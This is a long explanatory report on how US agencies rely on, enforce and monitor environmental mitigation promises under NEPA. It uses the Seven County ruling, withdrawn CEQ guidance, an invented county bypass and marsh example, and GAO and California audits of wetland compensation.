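In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies in all NEPA cases. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal railway regulator had written a full statement of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit had set the approval aside, partly because the regulator had not fully studied the extra drilling and refining the railway might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent.

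Under the majority opinion, judges should defer substantially to an agency's choices about what to study and in how much depth, as long as those choices fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". An agency need not analyse the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place. A court need not overturn an approval because of a defective statement, unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project after a better analysis.

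For a mitigated finding, the clearest consequence is that judges should be slower to second-guess the agency's forecast. If the agency explains why the new marsh will hold enough water and cites a comparable site, a challenger with a more pessimistic expert will probably lose. Congress had already moved in this direction in 2023, when it let agencies making this decision use any reliable data source and limited their duty to commission new research. The Second Circuit's advice in *Hoffman* that agencies write a full statement when significance is a "close call" also looks weaker now, partly because it drew on CEQ regulations that no longer exist.

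The ruling fits other parts of these cases less well. The railway already had a full statement, so the justices were deciding how thorough it had to be. An agency that makes a mitigated finding is claiming that it does not need to write one. If that claim is wrong, the law requires a statement, and it is hard to excuse the error on the ground that the agency would have approved the project anyway. *O'Reilly* also rested on a missing explanation, and a judge cannot defer to reasoning that the agency did not give. *O'Reilly*'s treatment of the 72 earlier permits is easier to challenge, because agencies will cite *Seven County* to argue that they can leave other projects out of their analysis.

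Not every recent agency win results from *Seven County*. In March, two months before the Supreme Court decided that case, the Fifth Circuit (2025) upheld a Corps permit for expanding an oil terminal near Corpus Christi against claims about seagrass and wetlands. Anyone preparing or challenging a finding should look for decisions issued since *Seven County* in the project's circuit and check whether the agency explained its mitigation or merely listed it.

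### Working out the residual effect

Deference may help an agency in court, but it doesn't change how much water the marsh can hold. The agency can check its margin with simple arithmetic, as shown below with invented numbers.

Suppose the road would cause 100 units of harm without mitigation and the threshold of significance is 20 units. The county promises that the new marsh will cut the harm by 90 percent. That would leave 10 units, half the threshold, so the finding of no significant impact appears justified.

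That result assumes that the county builds the marsh. Suppose sponsors keep only 80 percent of such promises. Across many similar roads, eight in ten leave 10 units of harm and two in ten leave the full 100, so the average is 28 units, above the threshold of 20. In general, the average is 100 minus 90 times the share of promises kept, so meeting the threshold requires sponsors to keep at least 80/90 of their promises, or about 89 percent.

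If every sponsor keeps its promise but the marshes cut the harm by 70 percent instead of the expected 90, the residual effect is 30 units on every road. The table combines the two problems.

| Share of promises kept | 90% cut in harm | 80% cut in harm | 70% cut in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 90% | 19 | 28 | 37 |
| 80% | 28 | 36 | 44 |

*Average residual effect in invented units. The threshold is 20.*

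To stay at or below the threshold, the share of promises kept multiplied by the cut in harm must be at least 80 percent. Only three of the nine combinations meet this requirement, one of them with no margin. Small shortfalls in both factors are enough to miss it.

The averages describe an agency's whole set of permits better than they describe one road. If the county builds either the whole marsh or none of it, families downstream will experience 10 units of harm or 100, not 28. Even when sponsors keep 89 percent of their promises and the average is acceptable, about one road in nine does five times the harm that the threshold allows. The average can describe a single road when the county does part of the work. If it digs 12 of the 15 acres, and each acre contributes equally, the reduction falls from 90 units to 72 and the residual effect is again 28.

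An agency can deal with weak performance by asking for a larger marsh. If local evidence suggests that 15 acres will cut the harm by only 70 units, 18 acres should cut it by 84 and leave 16, again assuming that each acre contributes equally. The Corps left out this kind of calculation in *O'Reilly*, though it would fit on one page of an assessment. Requiring a larger marsh doesn't help when the sponsor never builds it. Even if each new marsh replaced all the lost flood storage, sponsors would have to build four out of every five to bring the average harm down to 20 units.

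## Making the commitment binding and monitored

The Council on Environmental Quality's 2011 guidance set out steps for making a sponsor's mitigation promise binding and checking that the sponsor keeps it. The guidance was never legally enforceable, and CEQ has since withdrawn it. The steps are still a good checklist because sponsors have the same reasons to drop a promise as they did then.

### Legal authority and money

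The agency should first name the law that lets it require the measure, because NEPA gives it no such power. For the bypass, the Army Corps of Engineers can put conditions on the wetland permit that cover the new marsh, but those conditions may not cover a promise to keep heavy trucks off the road at night. If the finding also depends on that promise, the Corps has to identify another authority that can impose the truck restriction and consider what happens if that authority doesn't impose it.

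CEQ noted that an agency can take remedial steps only while the federal government still has a decision to make about the project or conditions to enforce. Once the Corps has issued the county's permit, most of its remaining authority over the project comes from the permit's conditions, so they need to stay in force for the life of the road.

CEQ accepted that an agency carrying out its own mitigation may be unable to identify funds in future budgets, but said it should at least commit to seeking them. If the agency can foresee a shortage, it should disclose that in the assessment and work out how the shortage would affect the environment. It could then usually go ahead without the money, unless the mitigation was essential to a mitigated finding. The Army had a blunter rule, which CEQ reprinted as a model: "unless money is actually budgeted and manpower assigned, the mitigation does not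 exist."

A permitting agency usually relies on someone else to fund the mitigation, but it can ask for evidence that the work will be done, such as the deed to the farmland. A bond that would pay another contractor to finish the marsh is better than a line in next year's county budget, which a new council can delete.

### A standard with a number and a date

CEQ advised agencies to specify each commitment "in terms of measurable performance standards or expected results", and to state when the work would start and how long the obligation would last. "The county will provide replacement wetland" does none of this, so the county could keep that promise with a poor wetland in an unsuitable place.

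Suppose the ten acres under the road now hold 20 acre-feet of floodwater (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot). The assessment predicts that the new marsh will cut the harm by 90 percent, which means storing 18 acre-feet if harm is proportional to lost storage. If the threshold of significance is 20 percent of the original harm, the finding remains sound as long as the marsh stores at least 16 acre-feet. The permit should require 18, so that the county would be in breach before the finding became wrong, leaving some time for repairs.

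The deadline for the new marsh matters as much as the numerical requirement. The Corps could forbid any filling of the old marsh until the new one holds water. This would prevent a gap in flood protection but might delay the road by several years. A less restrictive condition would require the county to own and grade the farmland before it places any fill, and to finish planting before it opens the road. That would leave the families with less flood protection for a few seasons, and the assessment should include an estimate of the added risk.

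Some commenters on the draft guidance thought detailed planning would add complexity and reduce flexibility, and warned that the burden might push agencies and applicants toward less comprehensive mitigation. CEQ answered that it wanted detailed plans only where a finding depended on mitigation, and that agencies that responded by proposing less harmful projects would be doing what NEPA intended. That is the best case, but a sponsor might instead choose the mitigation that is easiest to measure, such as a concrete basin with a known volume in place of a marsh that would also shelter birds. An agency can guard against this by setting a standard for each function it is relying on, though each added standard makes monitoring more expensive.

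CEQ also revised the guidance to recommend that agencies analyse a fallback in advance. If the finished marsh stores only 14 acre-feet, the county will need somewhere to dig more storage. It can easily buy an option on five adjoining acres before the road raises the price of the land. At the same storage per acre, they would bring the total to about 18.7 acre-feet.

### Who is responsible, and where it is written

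The Council on Environmental Quality wanted the responsible parties, the requirements and any enforcement clauses written into binding documents such as permits, grants, leases, agreements and contracts. It suggested including penalties where the law allows them. A finding of no significant impact explains the agency's reasoning, but a county carrying out the project has to follow the permit, and its builder has to follow the construction contract. If promised planting appears only in the environmental assessment, the builder has no reason to include it in the price.

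Naming an office works better than naming the whole county or a person, who will retire. Enforcement also depends on the type of document. With a grant, an agency can withhold the final payment until the planting is done. A permit has no final payment, so the condition has to prevent the sponsor from doing something it wants to do, such as filling the marsh or opening the road, until then.

CEQ let the lead agency share monitoring with other agencies or the sponsor, but the lead agency kept ultimate responsibility. CEQ also advised that outside experts who help plan mitigation and monitoring should have no financial interest in carrying out the plans. This advice makes sense for the county's marsh, where a firm that hopes to win the maintenance contract should not also decide whether the marsh needs maintenance.

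### Both kinds of monitoring

Implementation monitoring would show whether the county dug and planted fifteen acres, and effectiveness monitoring would show whether the marsh stores the water. CEQ let agencies decide how much monitoring most projects needed, based on factors such as public safety, protected resources and the intensity of the impact. But it called monitoring "essential" when mitigation is the reason for not writing a full environmental impact statement.

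An inspector can easily check implementation by visiting with the drawings and counting the acres. Checking effectiveness is harder, and some of the work has to come before construction, because nobody can measure the old marsh once it is under an embankment. The Army's rules, as CEQ summarised them, called for a source of expertise, measurements that others could repeat, a baseline study, a control to isolate the effect of the mitigation, and results early enough to act on. For the bypass, the control could be a water gauge in a similar valley nearby. Without one, the county could blame a flood on a wet winter when the mitigation had failed, or credit the mitigation when the winter had been dry.

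Sponsors often do their own monitoring. CEQ thought this could be appropriate with a clear framework of accountability and oversight. At a minimum, the agency should receive the raw measurements as well as the sponsor's conclusions and make some visits of its own.

### Publishing the results

CEQ told agencies to make the assessment and the finding available, for instance on a website, and encouraged them to release monitoring reports without waiting for requests. Some commenters preferred that agencies release the reports only when citizens asked, and worried about confidential information. CEQ agreed that an agency might need to protect business secrets or the location of a sacred site, but said environmental monitoring results are rarely confidential.

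Publication is probably the cheapest of these safeguards. The official who signed the finding will have moved on to other permits, but the families downstream will still care about the level of the marsh every spring. They can help enforce the commitments only if they know what the county promised and have the monitoring data.

### The Army's system, and a register for the bypass

CEQ attached the Army's regulations to its guidance as an example of the whole process. The Army treated mitigation that supported a finding as legally binding. The unit proposing an action was ultimately responsible for the mitigation and had to write it into any contracts. The Army tracked results through an environmental management system, a routine of audits and management reviews based on the international standard ISO 14001. The regulations also called for a monitoring report comparing actual results with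 the assessment's predictions. Most agencies never learn how the two compare. If essential measures were not carried out and significant harm was likely, the unit had to begin a full impact statement.

Commenters pointed out that this example mostly concerned actions an agency performs itself, and they were right that the Army can direct its own bases more easily than the Corps can supervise a county. The Department of Defense has also issued new NEPA procedures since 2025, so the old Army rules are more useful as a model than as a citation. A permitting agency can get much of the benefit by publishing a one-page register and keeping it up to date. This one uses the invented figures for the bypass.

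| Commitment | Standard | Deadline | Responsible office | Where it binds | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the land | Title to 15 acres, option on 5 more | Before any fill | County attorney | Permit | Recorded deed and option |
| Build the marsh | 15 acres graded and planted to the approved drawings | Grading before any fill, planting before the road opens | County engineer | Permit and construction contract | Agency site visits |
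| Store floodwater | At least 18 acre-feet | Third year after planting, then as long as the road is open | Public works | Permit | Yearly survey by an independent engineer |
| Maintain the outlet | Clear of silt and debris | Every autumn | Public works | Permit and maintenance fund | Published report, agency spot checks |
| Repair a shortfall | Extra acres dug until storage reaches 18 acre-feet | Within a year of a failed survey | County engineer | Permit and bond | New survey |

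The last column should describe something a stranger could look at, because an entry like "County to confirm" would let the county pass every check by sending an email.

### California's requirement

California law requires part of this checklist. Under the California Environmental Quality Act, the state's counterpart to NEPA, the rough equivalent of a mitigated finding is a "mitigated negative declaration". A state or local agency that adopts one must also adopt a programme for monitoring or reporting on the mitigation, and must make the measures enforceable through permit conditions, agreements or other means. Agencies commonly meet the monitoring or reporting requirement with a table much like the register above.

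The California rule is more durable than the federal guidance because it is in a statute, so a new administration can't remove it with a notice. Its weakness is that it requires only implementation monitoring, meaning the programme has to ensure compliance while the project goes ahead. An agency could satisfy it by confirming that the county planted fifteen acres, without measuring how much water they hold. A county building its own road would also normally be the lead agency under the state law, so it would write and run the programme that checks its own promise.

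### How the federal rules came and went

For most of this history, federal policy on mitigated findings was advisory. CEQ first addressed mitigated findings in its regulations in 2020, when it required them to state the enforceable mitigation requirements or commitments they relied on and the legal authority for them. In 2024, under a different administration, it also required a monitoring and compliance plan when an agency relied on mitigation to reach the finding. This was the closest federal agencies came to a general rule like California's, and it lasted about seven months. In February 2025, in *Iowa v. Council on Environmental Quality*, a federal judge in North Dakota vacated the 2024 regulations because CEQ had no authority to issue binding ones.

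By then the administration had already decided to remove the rest of CEQ's NEPA regulations. According to the Department of the Interior's final rule, *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), President Trump revoked a 1977 executive order on 20 January 2025 that had directed CEQ to issue regulations and other agencies to follow them, and he gave CEQ 30 days to propose rescinding them. CEQ published the repeal on 25 February, and it took effect on 11 April. The final version followed in January 2026. The National Law Review's *CEQ Formally Repeals NEPA Regulations Leading to a New Look for NEPA* (2026) called this largely a formality because the text had not changed.

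The 2011 guidance stayed in place for more than a year after CEQ repealed its regulations. On 29 June 2026 CEQ withdrew 18 memos issued between 1976 and 2024, according to Harvard EELP, Harvard Law School's environmental and energy law programme. CEQ cited the repeal of its regulations, Congress's amendments, revoked executive orders and new case law. The 2011 guidance is almost certainly one of the 18, since it falls within those years and CEQ's *Archived Guidance & Memos* now lists it as withdrawn. CEQ labels withdrawn documents with a standard warning not to rely on them for its current views.

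The 2011 guidance may come back in some form. The Department of Energy's *Notification of Withdrawal of Certain CEQ Guidance Documents* (2026) reports that CEQ intends to review all the withdrawn documents and decide whether to update, replace or abandon them. Until then, anyone drafting a finding can copy the 2011 steps but should cite the agency's own procedures and the law that authorizes the permit.

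### The wording agencies now work from

CEQ replaced its regulations with a model text that agencies may adapt, the *Agency NEPA Procedures Template*, and issued the current version in September 2025. CEQ's *Agency NEPA Implementation Guidance* encourages agencies to follow the template but states that it is not binding. Under the template, a mitigated finding will state any "mitigation requirements enforceable by the agency or voluntary mitigation commitments" that will avoid significant effects. The finding must also give the authority for the mitigation and any monitoring or enforcement provisions that apply.

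In 2011 CEQ approved mitigated findings where the process produced enforceable measures. The 2020 regulation was ambiguous about whether a "commitment" had to be enforceable, and the template resolves the ambiguity by allowing a finding to rest on a voluntary promise that no one can enforce. This has some merit, because some agencies have no power to impose a useful measure that a sponsor is willing to take, and the template at least requires them to disclose which promises are voluntary. But the judges who upheld mitigated findings looked for mandatory measures, so an agency that relies on a voluntary one risks losing in court as well as the mitigation not happening.

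A bracketed note in the template also invites agencies to add details of their monitoring and compliance plans and to describe conditions in grants and permits. An agency that adopts the template can therefore keep nearly everything CEQ recommended in 2011, or very little of it. The template's section on full environmental impact statements says that NEPA "does not require or authorize" agencies to impose mitigation.

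The Department of Energy used to require a mitigation action plan, a separate document explaining how it would carry out the measures a finding depended on. White's *DOE NEPA Implementing Procedures*, a slide presentation by one of the department's NEPA compliance officers, lists "Remove requirements for a Mitigation Action Plan" among the important changes in the new procedures. These came into use on 30 June 2025, and DOE (2025) published them on its website, outside the Code of Federal Regulations. Energy staff may still write such plans, but a project's neighbours can no longer point to a rule requiring one.

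Interior, whose Bureau of Land Management approved the Utah oil and gas survey, finished its changes on 24 February 2026, moving most of its procedures out of regulation and into a handbook. It said this would let it change policy more quickly, and argued that no outsiders had a legally recognised interest in the old procedures because they governed only its internal process. The move is partly a return to earlier practice, since Interior kept its procedures in a departmental manual until 2008. One mitigation provision that it kept in regulation covers emergencies, where the official in charge is to consider mitigating foreseeable harm "to the extent practical and consistent with agency authority". A duty only to consider mitigation is weak, but reasonable in an emergency such as a wildfire.

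The handbook is a nuisance for reviewers because the agency can change it quickly, so the current version may not be the one the agency followed. Anyone examining a finding from Interior or another department should get the version in force on the day the official signed it. The National Law Review reported that most of the new procedures keep categorical exclusions and emergency rules in regulation and move the rest, usually including the mitigation provisions, into nonbinding guidance.

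### Changing a project so that it fits an exclusion

On 9 April 2026, CEQ (2026) issued guidance that extends the idea of a mitigated finding to categorical exclusions. It also rescinded the 2010 version.

Under CEQ's template, once a project fits an excluded category, the agency looks for extraordinary circumstances, meaning conditions that make a normally harmless action likely to do significant harm. If it finds any, it can still use the exclusion if it decides that significant harm is unlikely anyway or modifies the action to avoid that harm. Suppose a county wants to resurface a road that runs past a heron colony. Resurfacing is in an excluded category, but the noise in spring would drive the birds off their nests. The county moves the work to October, and the agency records the change and ends its review.

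This is a good result for the herons and the county, and an assessment would have added little. The case for the procedure weakens the more the modification resembles a promise. A replacement marsh, for example, fits poorly with wording about modifying an action "to avoid those effects". An agency that stretched the wording to cover one would have no assessment to show that the marsh was big enough. The template requires the agency to document its decision but lets it choose the form, which could be a checklist. It also has a monitoring provision for findings but none for modified exclusions.

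Some agencies have also reduced the number of circumstances that trigger a closer look. Interior removed highly controversial environmental effects and possible violations of environmental laws from its list. It explained that people had misread the first as covering any unpopular project, and that the second raised questions beyond NEPA's procedures. Both explanations are plausible, but the shortest review seems inappropriate for a project that might break a pollution law.

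Agencies now have more categorical exclusions available. *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms*, a government release on EIN Presswire, reported that agencies had adopted 195 since the start of the administration and described the policy as a "Categorical Exclusions-First Approach". The National Law Review warned that agencies may now create exclusions without public comment, and that this could expose projects to lawsuits where another law still requires comment.

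### Reasons for the changes and objections to them

The administration's main argument for the repeal is that the regulations cause delay. In the Associated Press' *White House completes plan to curb bedrock environmental law* (2026), CEQ's chairman, Katherine Scarlett, said that the repeal would "slash needless layering of bureaucratic burden". According to the same report, many Democrats also think the law has become mired in red tape, although they objected that a House bill then under debate would cut public input and restrict the courts too much. CEQ responded to the worry that agencies would diverge by saying that it had convened a working group and supplied the template to keep them consistent.

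Eighteen attorneys general from Democratic-led states urged the agencies to withdraw the rollbacks, which they called unlawful. The National Law Review reported that this had made no measurable difference by February 2026. Farber (2026), a law professor, judged in *What's Left of NEPA?* that three years of changes had dramatically weakened the law, and found it remarkable that reformers still wanted to weaken it further.

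Avoiding delay is a reasonable ground for shortening studies, but a weaker one for dropping mitigation plans and monitoring, because most of that work happens after the sponsor has its permit. Filling in the register for the bypass might take an afternoon once the assessment's calculations were done. Most of the staff time would go to surveys and site visits over the following decades. For small projects, an agency could fairly argue that its inspectors are more useful elsewhere, but that argument is much harder to make about the one measure that allowed the agency to skip a full statement.

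### Permits that are harder to reopen

The wording of permit conditions may soon matter more. On 1 December 2026 Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act and sent it to the President. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the bill's NEPA amendments the most substantial since NEPA was enacted, in *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). The bill would bar agencies from revoking, suspending or materially changing a permit once a project with a non-federal sponsor, such as the county, had all its federal approvals. It would cover permits in effect on or after 6 November 2026.

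The National Law Review's *Diving into BAAJA* lists six exceptions, among them a court order, fraud and a material breach of the permit. The agency would have to prove that one applied, and if it failed, the sponsor could recover legal fees and the costs of delay. Another exception, for action under "any applicable law or regulation", is so broad that courts may have to decide how much the bar still restricts agencies, so an agency shouldn't rely on a reading in its favor.

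If the permit required a marsh and the county never built it, the Corps could point to a clear breach. Enforcement is harder if the county builds the marsh exactly as drawn but it stores only 12 acre-feet. If the permit requires only that the county "construct fifteen acres of wetland", the county has complied, and the Corps would have to look for another exception, such as the one for urgent and substantial harm revealed by new information. A condition to "store at least 18 acre-feet" would make the shortfall itself a breach. The permit condition should therefore include the storage figure and the survey method, even if the assessment already gives the figure.

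## What audits show about whether mitigation is carried out and works

A storage figure in the permit gives the Army Corps of Engineers something to enforce. To judge how far to trust the county, an official would also want to know how often other sponsors have kept similar promises. The best evidence would be a list of past mitigated findings that records whether each sponsor carried out the measures and whether the measures kept the harm below the threshold. Nobody appears to have compiled such a list or otherwise audited mitigated findings systematically.

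An audit would be hard to start because the government has no complete count of its environmental assessments, and sponsors' promises are spread across thousands of separate permits, leases, grants and contracts. The closest thing to a study of the subject, Fristik's *Mitigation Under NEPA* (2012), compared agencies' rules but did not examine their results. Fristik, who worked at the US Department of Agriculture, looked at the Army and at Rural Development, the department's lender for water systems and other rural infrastructure. Both agencies used legally enforceable agreements to hold sponsors to their mitigation. The Army's rules went much further on funding and monitoring, while Rural Development's left outcomes "relatively uncertain or unknown".

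Fristik also noticed that agencies and consultants padded their mitigation lists with permits that the law already required and with standard building practices. A sponsor that obtains its ordinary permits but leaves out the one difficult measure can therefore still score well in an audit of a long list.

The rest of the evidence comes from similar promises, mostly about wetlands. Section 404 of the Clean Water Act, the law behind the county's permit, lets the Corps require permit holders to compensate for the wetlands they fill. Some of the permits that auditors examined probably rested on mitigated findings, as the one in *O'Reilly* did, but the auditors did not sort them by type of environmental review.

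The wetland figures could overstate or understate how well other mitigation promises are carried out. Wetland permits are binding and backed by a specialist agency, so sponsors may keep those promises better than voluntary ones. But creating a wetland is also among the hardest kinds of mitigation, and a county would probably have more success with a promised noise wall.

### What the Corps had in its files

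The clearest figures on supervision come from *Wetlands Protection* (2005), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It covered seven of the Corps's 38 districts. Those seven accounted for over two-thirds of the wetland compensation that individual permits required in fiscal year 2003. The auditors read 152 files on fiscal year 2000 permits that required the permit holder to do the compensation work itself, as the county would. They chose that year so that permit holders would have had time to start the work and report on it.

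The auditors also read the files of 85 mitigation banks and 12 in-lieu-fee programmes. A mitigation bank improves wetlands and sells permit holders credits for the improvement. In an in-lieu-fee programme, permit holders pay a fee to an organisation, usually a public or non-profit body, which does the work later.

| Who does the work | Files | Files where the Corps required monitoring reports | Of those, files with at least one report | Files with evidence of an inspection |
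|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit holder | 152 | 89 | 21 (24%) | 23 (15%) |
| Mitigation bank | 85 | 60 | 42 (70%) | 31 (36%) |
| In-lieu-fee programme | 12 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The Corps had never asked for a report in 63 of the 152 permit files. Requirements varied by district, from Charleston, which required no reports, to Seattle, which always required them. Two districts had received none of the reports they required, while Jacksonville had received 69 percent.

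One file concerned a residential golf community in Florida. In May 2000 the Corps let the developer fill more than 430 acres of wetland on condition that it enhance over 1,000 acres, create 13 more and report every year for five years. The file contained no reports and no evidence of an inspection.

District officials blamed a lack of staff and the Corps's instructions. Its operating procedures called inspections essential but ranked them as low-priority work, to be done only after a district had met its goals for issuing permits. Officials said headquarters had once warned them that spending too much on low-priority work would cost them part of their budget.

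GAO checked files and did not visit the wetlands, so its figures measure how closely the Corps watched its permit holders and cannot show whether the golf developer did the work. Jacksonville could not find complete records for 13 of the 55 permits in GAO's random sample. New Orleans could not identify the right permits from its database, so district staff picked them. For these reasons GAO did not project its results to all permits, although the head of the Corps's regulatory branch thought other districts would have similar results.

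### How supervision has changed since 2005

There is little newer evidence. Minkin and Ladd (2003), two Corps employees in New England, wrote in *Success of Corps-Required Wetland Mitigation in New England* that comprehensive studies of whether compensation worked had generally not been done. Morgan and Hough (2015) reviewed the studies of the previous fifteen years and found an overall decline in evaluations.

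The main recent audit, GAO's *Clean Water Act* (2026), again tested the Corps's supervision of wetland compensation, a promise similar to those in mitigated findings. The auditors read 85 files from the Jacksonville, Omaha and St. Paul districts, covering 28 mitigation banks, 27 in-lieu-fee sites and 30 projects that permit holders carried out themselves.

Supervision had improved. Every permit and bank agreement in the sample required monitoring reports. Every bank with at least a year of monitoring had filed one, as had nearly all (76 to 99 percent) of the permit holders in St. Paul and Omaha. In 2005 only 13 percent of St. Paul's bank files contained evidence of an inspection. By 2026 the district had inspected every bank in the sample with at least a year of monitoring and nearly all the permit holders' projects.

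Jacksonville did best on permit holders' reports in the 2005 review but was the weakest of the three districts on the same measure in 2026. Its officials said they oversee more of these projects than any other district, receive hundreds of reports a year and cannot check that each one has arrived. They choose which sites to inspect by risk. That may be a sensible use of a small staff, but a failing marsh could go unnoticed for a long time if its sponsor doesn't send reports.

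The 2008 federal rule on wetland compensation probably explains part of the improvement. It requires a twelve-part mitigation plan for every project and steers permit holders toward buying bank credits rather than doing the work themselves. St. Paul also set up a central team around 2023 to check its 135 banks and in-lieu-fee sites for missing reports and overdue inspections.

GAO warned that its samples don't represent the whole country, and it generally avoided direct comparison with its 2005 figures because it had chosen the districts and files differently. As before, it counted reports and inspections and did not measure wetlands. The closest figure to a measure of outcomes is an estimate from St. Paul officials that about 75 percent of the banks and in-lieu-fee sites under active monitoring were mostly or fully compliant. That estimate is the district's own judgement and leaves out permit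 holders who build their own wetlands.

Nearly all the files had measurable performance standards, but in several, the standards in the original plan had changed or disappeared by the time of the monitoring reports. District officials said this can be legitimate, for instance when drought makes a target unrealistic. But with a mitigated finding, somebody needs to check whether the weaker standard still keeps the harm below the threshold. If the permit required the county's marsh to store 18 acre-feet but the standard in the fifth annual report was only to "support wetland plants", it could pass every inspection even if the houses flooded.

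Congress had also asked how soon compensation begins and ends relative to the damage it offsets. GAO had to drop this question because the Corps does not collect the data. Its regulations do not require permit holders to report when they start. The Corps therefore has no comprehensive record of how long people downstream typically wait for a lost marsh to be replaced.

### Site visits in California

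Ambrose, Callaway and Lee (2007) visited mitigation sites for *An Evaluation of Compensatory Mitigation Projects Permitted Under Clean Water Act*. The study, commissioned by California's water board, covered certifications the state issued between 1991 and 2002 under section 401 of the Clean Water Act, which operates alongside the federal permit. These certifications again involve similar promises, not mitigated findings, but this is the strongest study here because it measured both compliance and the condition of the resulting wetlands.

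The researchers looked for 429 files and found 257. They assessed 143 of these and visited the mitigation sites for 129 of them, 204 sites in all. At each site they mapped the boundary by GPS and scored how far the permit holder had met each condition, from 0 percent for no attempt to 100 percent for full compliance. They then used a standard field method to rate the wetland's surroundings, water, physical structure and plant life. To decide what counted as a good rating, they used the same method at 47 reference wetlands around the state.

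Permit holders complied fairly well on average, scoring 84 percent for meeting the state's conditions, but only 46 percent of the files met every condition. The average score for mitigation plans, which usually contained more detailed requirements, was 81 percent, and only 16 percent of files met everything in the plan. A mitigated finding depends on particular measures, so compliance with those measures matters more than the average, which can hide a failure to carry them out.

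The permits allowed about 217 acres of damage, some of it temporary, and required 445 acres of mitigation. The researchers measured 417 acres on the ground. In 72 percent of the files, the permit holder had provided at least the required area. But in 28 percent of the files there was still less wetland than before, and 27 percent of the mitigation acreage was drier land outside federal water protection.

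The condition of the wetlands was much worse than the paperwork would suggest. Only 19 percent of the files had mitigation in the "optimal" class. Just over half were sub-optimal, and about a quarter were marginal or poor. Compliance was a weak guide to condition, since differences in compliance accounted for only about 13 to 21 percent of the variation in wetland scores, depending on the measure. Meeting the acreage requirement accounted for less than 2 percent. (In one place the researchers wrote that there was "no relationship" between compliance and condition, which goes a little further than their own numbers.)

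Ambrose and colleagues blamed the permit conditions. Agencies had focused on plants and paid too little attention to water, and the sites scored better for their plant communities than for their hydrology. That is a bad sign for the bypass, because its finding of no significant impact depends on the marsh taking floodwater. A marsh with healthy plants could meet the usual permit conditions and still sit too high to take the stream's overflow.

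This result calls for caution because nobody had measured the wetlands that the projects destroyed, and some of those may have been in poor condition too. The researchers thought a net loss of wetland function was probable but said their study could not prove it. Some sites were also young. The oldest certification was only about sixteen years old when the report came out, and a created wetland can take longer than that to mature.

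Other features of the sample make the results look too good. The researchers had to exclude 13 of the 257 files they found because of possible compliance problems, such as a sponsor filling a wetland and doing no mitigation. Counting all 13 as failures would lower the 46 percent for full compliance by two to four points. The 172 missing files leave a much larger gap, because nobody knows how those permit holders behaved.

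### Acres and functions across the country

For the National Research Council's *Compensating for Wetland Losses Under the Clean Water Act* (2001), an expert committee reviewed the national programme, which involves a similar promise. The committee visited or reviewed projects in Florida, Illinois and southern California, took briefings, and examined the scientific literature and government data. It did not draw a random sample, so its findings are more an informed judgement than a measured rate.

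From 1993 to 2000 the Corps each year allowed permit holders to fill about 24,000 acres of wetland and required about 42,000 acres of compensation, or roughly 1.8 acres for each acre lost. If sponsors had delivered all of it, the country would have gained wetland. The committee found that sponsors often failed to start required projects or meet permit conditions, but that existing data, including the Corps's, were not enough to measure the shortfall.

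*Success of Wetland Mitigation Projects* (Kihslinger 2008) gives a firmer number, crediting the council with finding that sponsors carry out between 70 and 76 percent of the mitigation that permits require. It also cites a review of Michigan sites with a much lower figure, 29 percent of permits. Some of the difference may come from counting permits instead of the amount of work done. If a permit counts as a failure whenever any part of the work is missing, the share of successful permits will be much lower than the share of work done, as it was in California.

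As a rough calculation, if the range applied to acres, 42,000 required acres would yield between 29,400 and 31,900 actual acres, which is more than the 24,000 lost. The programme could therefore lose about a quarter of its promised mitigation and still gain area. To avoid a net loss of flood storage or wildlife, each new acre would have to work at least 75 to 82 percent as well as the acre it replaced.

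The committee doubted the quality of the new acres and concluded that the programme was not meeting its goal of "no net loss" for wetland functions. Some sites met their permit conditions and were turning into working wetlands. Others met their conditions but lacked the rise and fall of water that makes a place a wetland. Sponsors worried that a site would be too dry to count, so they tended to dig permanently flooded ponds even where a seasonal marsh would have served the area better. Some permits specified plants that could not survive on the site.

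Permits seldom required monitoring for more than five years. Sites seldom matched natural wetlands that quickly, and some could need up to 20 years, so monitoring may end before it is clear whether the mitigation worked. The committee also found that sites often lacked legal and financial arrangements for long-term care, particularly where the permit holder did its own mitigation.

### Road projects that kept their promises

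The best contrary evidence concerns commitments much like the ones a county makes for a bypass. It comes from the *Environmental Commitment Compliance Process Review*, a 2007 joint study by California's transport department, Caltrans, and the Federal Highway Administration. Reviewers sent questionnaires to all twelve Caltrans districts and visited four. They concluded that the department appeared to be meeting its environmental commitments. They also reported that it had no uniform record or central store of the information, which made the conclusion hard to verify. The districts had chosen the sample projects themselves.

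Caltrans' *Process Review 09-07* (2010) followed up on projects that cities and counties build with federal money. Between January 2007 and September 2009, Caltrans processed federal environmental approvals for 2,002 of them. Only 34 needed measures to protect endangered species or historic sites, such as an old bridge due for demolition. The files for all 34 listed the commitments. Eight projects had reached final plans, and the plans for all eight included the commitments. Four had been through construction, and at all four the reviewers found the measures that would still be visible.

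Results of 34 out of 34, eight out of eight and four out of four are encouraging, and they show that a road agency can carry its promises from the environmental review into the builder's contract. The drawings and special provisions included the measures, down to the wording on the signs around protected areas. But the numbers are small. If commitments were carried out on only 80 percent of such projects, a sample of four would still show a perfect record about two times in five.

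The reviewers also couldn't verify most of the commitments by looking at the finished roads. Apart from demolition and replanting, nearly all of them concerned work before or during construction. The city or county had to hire approved biologists, survey for animals, train construction crews and buy conservation credits. The reviewers had difficulty finding evidence of the measures due before construction, and district environmental staff said they rarely received the follow-up reports. One local agency had written a full account of its work, with the attendance sheet from the training and a copy of the cheque for the credits, but the reviewers treated this as an exception.

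There are other reasons this evidence may not carry over to mitigated findings. The commitments were attached to categorical exclusions, so the projects were mostly modest, such as bridge replacements and wider roads. Wildlife and historic preservation agencies had helped set the measures, which gave each project another interested party. Caltrans was also reviewing its own programme, partly to decide whether it could go on checking by occasional review instead of examining every set of plans. None of this suggests the reviewers were wrong about the four finished sites, but an outside auditor might have looked harder for the pre-construction records.

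Caltrans checked whether mitigation was carried out, not whether it worked. A fence around a frog pond is visible after construction, but determining whether any frogs survived requires a biologist with a baseline survey.

### Missing records and missing mitigation

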